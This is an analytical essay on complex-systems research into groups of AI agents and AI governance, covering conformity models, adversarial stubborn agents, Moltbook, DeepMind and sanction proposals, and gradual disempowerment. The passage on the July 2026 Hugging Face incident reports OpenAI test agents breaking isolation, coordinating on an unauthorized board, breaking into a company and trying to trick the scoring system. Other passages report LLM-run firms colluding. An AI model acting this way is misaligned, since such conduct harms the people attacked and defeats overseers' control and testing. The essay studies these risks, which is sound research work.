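With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups split evenly between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved toward self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started out favoring biological sex classification (*m* = −0.4), some runs ended near agreement on that opinion and others near agreement on self-identification. When 45 started out favoring it, almost every run stayed with it. On energy, groups using the same model always returned to supporting renewables, however many agents started out supporting fossil fuels. Groups using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not get stuck on the opinion most agents started with on the gender question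 either.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured *P*(*m*), the probability that a single agent picks A when the collective opinion is *m*, and fitted it with

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. The number *β* measures conformity, or how strongly an agent's answer depends on the majority. If *β* is zero, the agent picks at random. The number *h* measures bias, and an agent is undecided, or equally likely to pick A or B, when *m* = −*h*. An agent with a bias of 0.2 toward A, for example, is undecided when 60% of the group supports B.

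Physicists know this rule from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and responds to the average of all the others. In that model, *β* is the inverse temperature and *h* is an external magnetic field.

### When a group gets trapped

Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. When the collective opinion is *m*, the next agent's vote is on average 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)). If this is higher than *m*, the group drifts toward A, and if it is lower, the group drifts toward B. It can come to rest only where

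*m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)).

Suppose *h* is positive, so the agents lean toward A. There is always a resting point on the A side, and the group can get trapped only if there is also a stable one on the B side. On a graph, the left side of the equation is a straight line with slope 1, the right side is an S-curve, and the resting points are where they meet. Raising *h* shifts the curve until it just touches the line on the B side. Any further increase removes the resting point there.

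Where the two touch, their slopes are equal. The slope of the curve is *β*(1 − tanh²(*β*(*m* + *h*))), and at a resting point the tanh equals *m*, so *β*(1 − *m*²) = 1. This has a solution on the B side only if *β* is above 1, namely *m* = −*s* with *s* = √(1 − 1/*β*). Putting *m* = −*s* into the resting condition and solving for *h* gives the boundary

*h*_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group with a bias below *h*_c can get trapped in the opinion it disfavors, and one with a bias above *h*_c can't.

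For *β* = 2, *s* is 0.707 and artanh(*s*) is 0.881, so *h*_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. With a bias of 0.2, the group has stable resting points at about *m* = 0.98 and *m* = −0.87, with the dividing line at *m* = −0.43. A group of 50 that starts with more than about 36 agents on the B side will usually end up with about 47 on that side. With a bias of 0.3, the group drifts back to A from any starting point.

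The trapped condition is a metastable state, which lasts a long time even though another state is more stable. Any finite group will eventually leave it by chance, but in this model the expected wait grows very quickly with the group's size.

A group can get trapped even when its agents have a strong preference. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the preference is weak, and an agent that sees an even split picks A only 69% of the time. At *β* = 4, however, the boundary rises to 0.54, so a group whose agents have a bias of 0.5 could still get trapped, although each agent would pick A 98% of the time when the others are evenly divided. If the theory holds outside the simulation, this is its most worrying implication, because a test of such an agent under neutral conditions would find almost nothing wrong.

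De Marzo and colleagues estimated *β* and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the region's boundary, they took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each, starting with about 95% of the agents on the disfavored side. They report that the boundary correctly separated the pairs for which the agents stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favored one. They turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the shares may differ for agents that reason first.

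### Which part was a risky prediction

These validation runs are a weaker test than they appear. The agents have no memory and each sees all the others, so *m* is the only fact about the group that can systematically affect the next answer. Once someone has measured *P*(*m*), ordinary probability theory gives the odds of every later state of the group, without any theory of magnets. If the runs had contradicted the boundary, the likely explanation would have been a bad measurement or a bad fit.

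The fitted curve is also less distinctive than its origin in physics suggests. The expression ½[tanh(*x*) + 1] equals 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*x*)), the logistic curve that statisticians routinely fit to choices between two options. The fit could still have failed if agents had sided with the minority, or had followed modest majorities but not near-unanimous ones. The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair, often with *β* above 1, as trapping requires. The risk of failure was modest, however, because earlier experiments had already found that language models follow majorities.

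A better test used stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. De Marzo and colleagues used *β* and *h* to predict how many stubborn agents would tip a group, then added them and observed when it tipped. On average, the predictions closely matched the observations, so the curve also worked in a situation where they had not measured it.

They also tried five wordings of the prompt. The curve stayed S-shaped, but *β* and *h* shifted enough that a pair could be inside the metastable region under one wording and outside it under another. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly with size while bias tended to shrink, so large groups may be easier to trap. *β* and *h* therefore describe a model answering a particular question in a particular format. Forecasting a deployed system would require measuring them again in that system and accounting for the agents'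 memory.

In this paper, "misaligned" means contrary to what the group does when it starts from an even split. The pairs include cats against dogs, pizza against pasta, and political questions on which people disagree. Settling on dogs does no harm, and on some questions the default could be the harmful position. The experiment measures whether a group keeps its default tendency, which matters for safety only where that tendency is worth keeping.

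This is the clearest case so far on the question of causation. Several of the researchers work at centers for complex systems, and the boundary comes directly from statistical physics. The method is also usable, because the code is public and a measured curve replaces many separate simulations. Given *β* and *h*, one can calculate the outcome for any starting point and any number of stubborn agents.

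### How many agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues write in their abstract that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a group irreversibly. In the case they illustrate, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 regular ones, making up 41% of the combined group, and the regular agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group only while they were present. At the other extreme, the paper reports that fewer than 10% were sometimes enough. Its systematic search went up to 30 stubborn agents for every 50 regular ones, so it could not find higher thresholds.

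The paper's equation for the tipping point helps explain this range. Solving it for a few values gives these approximate thresholds for a group of 50 regular agents:

| Conformity *β* | Bias *h* | Stubborn agents to tip the group away from its preferred opinion | To tip it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 34 | 11 |

(With no bias there is no preferred opinion, so the two thresholds are equal.)

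De Marzo and colleagues link the lowest thresholds to pairs deep in the metastable region, but strong conformity raises the threshold because the regular agents also conform to one another. By this equation, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the regular one can overturn a preferred opinion only if *β* is below about 1.5 and the bias is close to zero. Chance fluctuations in a group of 50 could lower the thresholds somewhat. Pushing a group back toward the opinion it prefers is much easier, so defenders might be able to free a trapped group with a few agents that hold to that opinion.

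The paper's reply to the complaint about numbers is reasonable. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few accounts that post often could look like a majority. An attacker could even show a single agent a forged list of peers. That attack needs no group, which shows that much of the result concerns how one model reacts to a list.

### Conventions among language models

Memory makes the group harder to predict. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies 24 copies of a model playing a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five interactions but aren't told that they belong to a group.

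With all four models tested, the whole group settled on the same letter as its convention. The process closely followed a mathematical model of the naming game that physicists had published in 2006 for much simpler agents. This match was not guaranteed, and it held for groups of up to 200.

The 2006 model also implies that every letter should win equally often when agents are unbiased, but some letters won far more often than others, even with language models whose first picks showed no detectable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time at first and 56.3% by their third interaction. The increase came from how agents responded to particular memories. An agent that remembered playing M against Q, then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

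Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that arises without individual bias. It is more accurate to say that each agent already had the bias, but only in response to certain histories, so a test without any history could not reveal it. They are still right to advise developers to test models both alone and after interactions with others.

They also added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, whereas experiments with people had suggested about 25%. The weaker letter was easier to displace, consistent with the asymmetry in De Marzo's equation. In some groups, the agents abandoned it on their own.

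Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. They also considered agreement trivial, because agents naturally repeat a letter that has worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked described the game as having one opponent. If pairs kept their first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree.

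The agents' measured behavior supports the reply. In their second interaction, agents almost always repeated their letter after a success and switched to their partner's letter after a failure. If they always did this, two agents that failed to match would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement must therefore depend on how agents use longer memories, which is less trivial than the critics supposed.

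### The order of speaking

De Marzo's theory needs only *m* because every agent sees every other. Many working systems instead pass a case from one agent to the next. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested such chains in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They use "interaction topology" to mean which agents see which others, in what order, and how the system combines their answers.

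One study used 5,760 invented credit applications and four agents with the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and tried all 24 orders of the agents. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order alone. It was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives the range for its larger models as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another.

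In a second arrangement, the four agents voted independently and another agent acted as judge. Order no longer mattered, as expected, since no agent saw another's vote. But the small model, acting as judge, approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. A 70-billion-parameter judge approved 75% of those with poor credit and 90% of those with the best credit. This contradicts the claim in the second half of the paper's full title that safety does not depend on model scale.

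In the chains of larger models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which later agents adopt the first agent's decision. But four copies of one model might also agree because each would have made the same decision alone. Comparing each agent's answer in the chain with its independent vote on the same application would distinguish the two explanations.

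The paper shows that arrangement matters, so a theory based only on the overall balance of opinion would miss something in these systems. It describes them as dynamical systems but doesn't give an equation for predicting the effect of a particular order. The idea of a cascade comes from economists, who described it among people in 1992.

### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit but meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It gave researchers a large group of agents that nobody had designed as an experiment. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analyzed its first eight months, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They found that, as on human sites, a few posts attracted a very large number of comments, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a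 post's age. But a discussion ten times as large had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to discussion size.

Such patterns are weak evidence that agents influence one another, because a site that shows popular posts first can produce some of them by itself. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence directly and found very little. Agents did not adapt their posts to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders appeared, and no consensus formed. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents did shift their content toward what had been upvoted, so the question isn't settled.

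*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of influence. Only 3.3% of interactions on Moltbook were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. By default, each agent fetches an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and works through its checklist. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts but complied once the site made it a step in the checklist. Reading the instruction file would probably be a better way to forecast activity on Moltbook than measuring conformity.

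Moltbook data also mix autonomous agent behavior with human prompting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) compared the timing of posts with the regular schedule of an unattended agent. Of the accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% showed signs of human prompting. Irregular timing can have other causes, but most of the accounts that came back first after a 44-hour shutdown were irregular posters, as expected if people restarted them by hand.

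None of this refutes the laboratory results. De Marzo's agents saw little except a list of opinions, while an agent on Moltbook also has its own instructions and a post to read. Agents may conform much less when they have something else to respond to. In a 2013 experiment, researchers randomly gave some contributions on a human site an extra upvote, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that this made further upvotes 32% more likely. Repeating this experiment on Moltbook would show how much its agents follow one another.

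### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how the agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. They divided up the work, and one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

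Some of this resembles conformity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes "We should obey collective" from one agent's reasoning and reports that the agent then tried an experiment that would make its own run fail. This evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to search the records, and they could not be sure they would have noticed if it had lied.

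No group model discussed here predicted when such coordination would arise. De Marzo's theory starts with agents that already see one another and choose between two fixed opinions. It has no variable for whether agents will build a communication channel or what they would gain from one. The naming game assumes that agents meet and are rewarded for matching. It might describe how the board's users came to share commands such as HOLD and STOP, but only after the board existed.

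Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) came closer in one respect. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, published seven months before the Hugging Face attack, they included unplanned communication between agents among the risks in an imagined electricity grid. They called the study exploratory, and it did not predict the conditions that would produce such communication. Even one of METR's investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

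The most informative clue is which tasks the agents discussed. The Russian security magazine Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the discussion on the board was about 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents that could not make honest progress looked for ways to trick the scoring system, and other agents had information they could use. On Moltbook, agents could talk freely to one another but had little reason to, and most conversations led to nothing.

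This suggests a hypothesis that researchers could test in a sealed environment. They could give groups of agents solvable or unsolvable tasks, vary whether other agents' notes would help, and record how an agent's chance of joining a shared effort depends on how many have already joined. This relationship would be the counterpart of *P*(*m*) for a group that acts instead of voting. If it had a similar shape and predicted when separate agents start to work together, the borrowed physics would have passed a much harder test than the experiment with two opinions and a list.

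## Research on societies of people and AI systems

The simulated groups described in the last section contained only language models. Outside the laboratory, companies use AI systems, officials take advice from them, and people compete with them for jobs. The broadest version of the complex-systems framing therefore treats people, AI systems and institutions as parts of one system.

### The group in Prague

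Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in 2022. The group is at Charles University in Prague, in a research center whose members include statistical physicists and evolutionary biologists. They started from the idea that an alignment problem arises wherever two systems with different goals meet, such as an AI system and its developer, or the developer and a government. Researchers usually study one of these boundaries and assume that the others have little effect on it. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought the problems might be too closely linked to study separately. For example, an AI system that is very good at predicting and persuading people could do everything its developer wants and still disrupt the politics that determine what the developer may build.

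The group considered hierarchical agency, in which agents are made up of other agents, to be one of the critical bottlenecks for alignment. For example, a company and its employees all pursue goals, as do a political movement and its followers. Game theory has precise concepts for agents on the same level, such as two competing firms, but the group saw no equally good theory of how a composite agent and its members shape each other. A cult, for example, makes its followers less independent as it becomes more purposeful. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" that covers influence in both directions.

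One reader pointed out that economists already use game theory to study firms and their managers, employees and contractors, and have found few simple solutions. A new theory would therefore have to explain something that theirs does not. In the title of a 2024 essay, Kulveit still called hierarchical agency a missing piece. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, lists that essay among the outputs of a wider area with an estimated 5 to 10 full-time researchers. The complex-systems framing clearly prompted this line of work, which has not yet produced a testable prediction or a method that others can use.

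A second project concerned what it means to align an AI system with a person whose wishes conflict. Suppose that two parts of someone mildly want to watch another episode and a third part badly wants to sleep. A vote among the parts favors the episode, while adding up the strength of their wishes may favor sleep. An assistant could claim to serve the person either way. The group also worried that an AI system might find consistent people easier to serve and so push its users to become more consistent. The problem is interesting, but one can state it without any theory of complex systems.

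When the agenda appeared, a critic objected that the boundary between developers and a very capable AI system is far more lethal than any other, and that solving the problems there requires skills that have almost nothing to do with politics or governance. Kulveit replied that they disagreed about whether AI progress would be sudden or continuous. If it is continuous, AI systems will have changed politics, and will be doing much of the alignment research, before anyone builds a system that could take over. If a single system can jump far ahead of the rest, the critic's priorities make more sense.

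Much of the group's later work is conceptual. *Predictive Minds* (2023) compares language models with brains as described by active inference, the theory that organisms reduce their prediction errors by revising their beliefs and by changing the world. It concludes that language models mostly fit the theory but lack a tight loop between acting and seeing the results. According to Kulveit, the group's recent directions are the psychology of language models and the long-run effects of AI on human influence.

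### A preference for machine-written text

The group's clearest experimental result comes from *AI–AI Bias* (2025) by Walter Laurito, Benjamin Davis and colleagues, including Gavenčiak and Kulveit. They had language models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films. Other instances of the models then had to choose between the two versions. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because some models favored whichever option came first.

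GPT-4 chose the description written by GPT-4 nearly 90% of the time for products, nearly 80% for papers and about 70% for films. This could reflect bias or better descriptions, so the researchers asked 13 people to make the same kind of choice. These people chose GPT-4's description only a little over a third of the time for products and about 60% for papers and films. The gap between GPT-4 and the people is large for products but much smaller for papers and films, and 13 people are too few to show what people in general prefer.

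The prediction could have failed, and other researchers can easily repeat the test on newer models. Its design comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one respect. Researchers had already found that language models favor their own writing when they grade text. The framing added the question of how such a preference would affect a market. If AI assistants choose suppliers or screen applicants, people who can't afford a good model to write for them might lose business to those who can. The experiment measured individual choices, so it does not show how large that effect would be.

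### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) made the group's best-known argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes power, or a person who uses one to do so. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without either, through many small decisions that each seem reasonable. Their argument runs as follows:

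1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.
3. AI weakens that need as it takes over work, administration and the production of culture. A state that raises most of its revenue from automated firms, for example, loses less when its citizens are poor or angry.
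4. Competition makes the change hard to refuse. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose to one that doesn't.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in the others. Rich firms can lobby governments and pay for persuasive media, and a culture that admires AI decision-makers will vote to give them more authority.
6. People may eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process, and the systems may stop providing what they need to live.

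The fifth step draws most on the complex-systems framing, and the severity of the outcome depends heavily on that step. As a toy model, suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by *x* units in each of the three systems, and each unit lost in one system causes a loss of *k* further units in each of the other two. The total loss in each system is then *L* = *x* + 2*kL*, so *L* = *x*/(1 − 2*k*). With *k* = 0.1, feedback makes the loss only a quarter larger, but with *k* = 0.4 it makes the loss five times as large. At *k* = 0.5 or above, the loss grows without limit. If governments respond to falling wages with taxes and transfers, *k* could even be negative. Predicting the severity therefore requires estimating how strongly the systems influence one another, not just showing that they do, and nobody has done so convincingly.

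A common objection is that people will own the AI systems and can live on the profits. But owners depend on courts and police to protect their property, and a state that no longer needs its citizens may stop providing that protection. Ownership is also very uneven, so many people might have neither wages nor much capital. Another objection is that if each AI system is loyal to its user, millions of people will have capable advisers warning them about the danger. Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure, because a firm can know that everyone is automating too fast and still lose money by stopping alone. This reply is good but incomplete, since the same advisers might help people negotiate and enforce agreements that they can't manage today. If the owners of the best systems were the only people who could coordinate this way, power would become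 extremely concentrated in their hands, which calls for different remedies than humanity as a whole losing control.

Oil states provide some historical evidence on the claim about states, because governments with large oil revenues also depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth made countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and did not find that growing reliance on oil had this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But oil states still need people as officials and soldiers, so they test only part of the argument.

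The idea also has precursors that did not use the complex-systems label. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a world in which AI systems pursue measurable targets more and more effectively while people gradually lose the ability to correct them. In 2021 Andrew Critch described automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer serve anyone. Kulveit and his colleagues added an account of why institutions served people in the first place. The complex-systems framing probably helped them find it, since the group's 2022 agenda had already proposed that alignment problems in different parts of society interact.

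*Gradual Disempowerment* also recommended tracking indicators, such as the share of economic output that goes to AI rather than to human labor. Kulveit, Douglas, David Krueger and others later published a list of concrete research projects. The most substantial measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used a language model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by scripting a personal decision that the user then carries out. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated conversations with the potential for distortion more favorably than others. That fits the claim that people may welcome a loss of influence. The study doesn't test whether institutions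 stop serving people they no longer need, which would require data on budgets, laws and wages over many years.

### Principles for regulators

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), by Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, is the published version of *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They draw lessons from public health and climate policy, where officials must also act under deep uncertainty. They point to feedback loops, such as when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, and to failures that could spread from AI systems into power grids and other infrastructure. They propose that regulators intervene early and in ways that can scale up, design institutions that adapt, and set risk thresholds that trigger a timely response.

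Exponential growth is a simple reason to act early. If the number of systems with a dangerous flaw doubles every month, a regulator that waits three months faces eight times as many. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* makes the related argument that law changes in small steps, while the computation used to train AI has roughly doubled every six months since 2010. It connects this mismatch to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only after society depends on it too much to change course. David Collingridge described the dilemma in a 1980 book on the control of technology, so regulators had a reason to act early without the complex-systems framing.

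Regulators and AI developers also had thresholds. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic's 2023 safety policy tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Complex-systems science could add a method for deciding where to set a threshold, for instance by estimating how many hospitals can rely on one model before its failure overwhelms the rest of the health system. The three principles don't supply such a number, and nobody has compared regulators who follow them with regulators who don't.

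### Markets for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make more specific proposals. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". To write a financial report, for example, one agent might plan the work, a second search for news, a third extract figures from company filings and a fourth analyze the trend. They warn that nobody may notice when patchwork AGI arrives, because tests usually examine one model at a time.

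They propose running such agents in a controlled market with four layers of defense: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. Many of the rules come from finance and economics. An agent would post a bond before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Circuit breakers, borrowed from stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading when activity rises abnormally fast.

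The layers are supposed to make up for one another's failures. If each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets through when the misses are independent, but one in ten gets through when all four miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues state that their framework needs failures to be largely uncorrelated, but they also expect that many agents may be copies of one model and that AI systems will help monitor them. A trick that works on the agents might then work on the monitors too. Complex-systems thinking should lead a designer to look for correlated failures, so the assumption that failures are largely uncorrelated is the one that most needs testing.

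The search for "intelligence cores" is the proposal that depends most on the framing. Monitors would map which agents work together and look for stable, closely connected groups that solve problems none of their members can solve alone. This uses the tools of network science, and someone who expected danger only from single models would have little reason to try it. An economist would have thought of the bonds, fees and circuit breakers without the framing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and nobody has tested the whole system. The Hugging Face incident casts doubt on one measure, insulating agents from the open internet, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation.

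### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) took up DeepMind's call for workable governance standards. They argue that training or instructing a model gives it only a norm, which it may ignore when breaking it benefits the model, whereas a rule also sets a penalty for breaking it. They therefore propose a governance graph, a public list of the statuses an agent can have and the evidence that moves it from one to another. In one version, an agent goes from active to warned, fined and suspended, and can regain its standing through good behavior.

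The mathematics comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested agents to a desired result. If an agent can gain at most Δ*u* by breaking a rule and the institution always catches it, a sanction *S* larger than Δ*u* removes the incentive. If the institution catches it only with probability *q*, the sanction has to exceed Δ*u*/*q*. For example, an agent that can gain $100 and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught will obey only if the fine is above $400. An agent that learns to hide its violations lowers *q*, so the scheme depends on good monitoring as much as on large fines.

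This is the only governance proposal here that its own developers have tested experimentally. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, had language models run two firms that made the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The researchers used GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six combinations, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximized profit. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and imposed warnings, suspensions, and fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

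Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with sanctions. The average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 3.10, 3.02 and 1.82. Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations, while the written ban raised GPT-5 mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The program took action in 81 of the 90 governed runs, so the firms did not simply obey once they knew the rules. They also received a notice about their standing in every round, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

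A larger problem is that the score measures how much the firms divide the market, which doesn't always raise prices. The score rises when each firm specializes in one product and dominates its market more than at the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone. The program based its fines partly on the same two signs. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that the researchers set out to replicate, the price of a product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is its total output, and each unit cost one firm 40 and the other 50 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms make about 47 and 27 units, and the price is about 63. Lin's firms often settled near 80 and 5. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' formula counts that as severe collusion, since each firm is more than three times as specialized as at equilibrium. Yet customers would pay 57.5, less than at equilibrium.

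The experiment therefore shows that sanctions against dividing a market can stop language models from doing so, but it doesn't show whether customers benefit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and want to try more firms and open communication between them. The work draws on mechanism design, computer scientists' older work on rules for software agents, and Elinor Ostrom's analysis of how communities govern shared resources. It owes little to complex-systems research. Antoine Augustin Cournot published the model of two competing firms in 1838, and economists have long known that individually sensible decisions by firms can harm everyone else.

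### "Alignment does not compose"

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence draws the most radical conclusion from the framing. Großmann argues, first, that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree, change their minds and may adopt new values under the influence of AI systems. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Third, AI systems that are each aligned could still harm society through their interactions.

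For the second claim, Großmann cites proofs that checking certain properties of neural networks takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and that no general procedure can do it for some kinds of system. He adds that rare failures matter at scale, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. But the proofs concern the hardest cases, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check. Großmann grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. By "not solvable" he means that no general guarantee exists, which is also true of bridges and medicines. Engineers and doctors therefore try to make failures rare and limit the damage.

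The third claim depends most on complex-systems thinking. Großmann writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning it doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. His evidence includes the work on conformity and speaking order described in the last section. He also cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organizations of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They show that current safety training often doesn't carry over to groups, which is a useful and testable claim. Whether full alignment would carry over depends on the definition of alignment. If an aligned agent must also consider what its group is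 doing, it would presumably refuse to join in some of the harm.

Großmann recommends that developers and governments continuously monitor AI's effects on society, prepare joint responses, and keep the people who deploy agents accountable. He ran no experiments, and no one has tested these measures together. Most of the advice doesn't depend on his argument. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology that people and institutions can control, also want society to become more resilient to its harms. The recommendation that follows most directly from his third claim is to test groups of agents as a whole, even when every member has passed its own tests.

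One of his examples is more hopeful than the argument it supports. In 2018 Ensign and colleagues studied software that predicts where crime will occur. When police send more officers to an area, those officers record more crime there, and the software learns from these records to direct still more officers to the same area. Ensign and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to prove why this loop runs away, and showed how to stop it by changing which records the software learns from. They could do this because they knew exactly how the records returned to the software. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the links between economy, culture and state on which *Gradual Disempowerment* depends.

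## Predicting a transformer's internal geometry from computational mechanics

Ensign and colleagues could stop the runaway loop in predictive policing because they knew exactly how it worked. Researchers have the same advantage with a neural network if they write the process that generates its training data. They can calculate what a perfect predictor of that data would have to keep track of, then look for it in the network's activations. The calculation comes from computational mechanics, a theory complexity scientists developed decades before language models. In 2024, researchers used it to make an unusually precise prediction: the activations of a small transformer trained on strings made from three letters would contain a particular fractal.

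### What a predictor has to remember

The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed computational mechanics, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces to methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids. The theory describes the least an observer must remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. Someone predicting tosses of a fair coin need not remember anything, while someone predicting the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 needs to remember only the last digit. If two pasts lead to the same forecast for everything that follows, the observer can forget the difference between them. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) defines a causal state as a set of pasts that are equivalent in this way. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves that a model built from causal states predicts as well as any model can, and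 that no smaller model does as well.

A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and may move to another state. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best they can do is assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, and the observer updates it with Bayes' rule after every symbol.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise prints 0. After printing, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely sees a 1. The probability of being in A and printing 1 was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, so the machine was in A with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. It may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.8 × 0.9 +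 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

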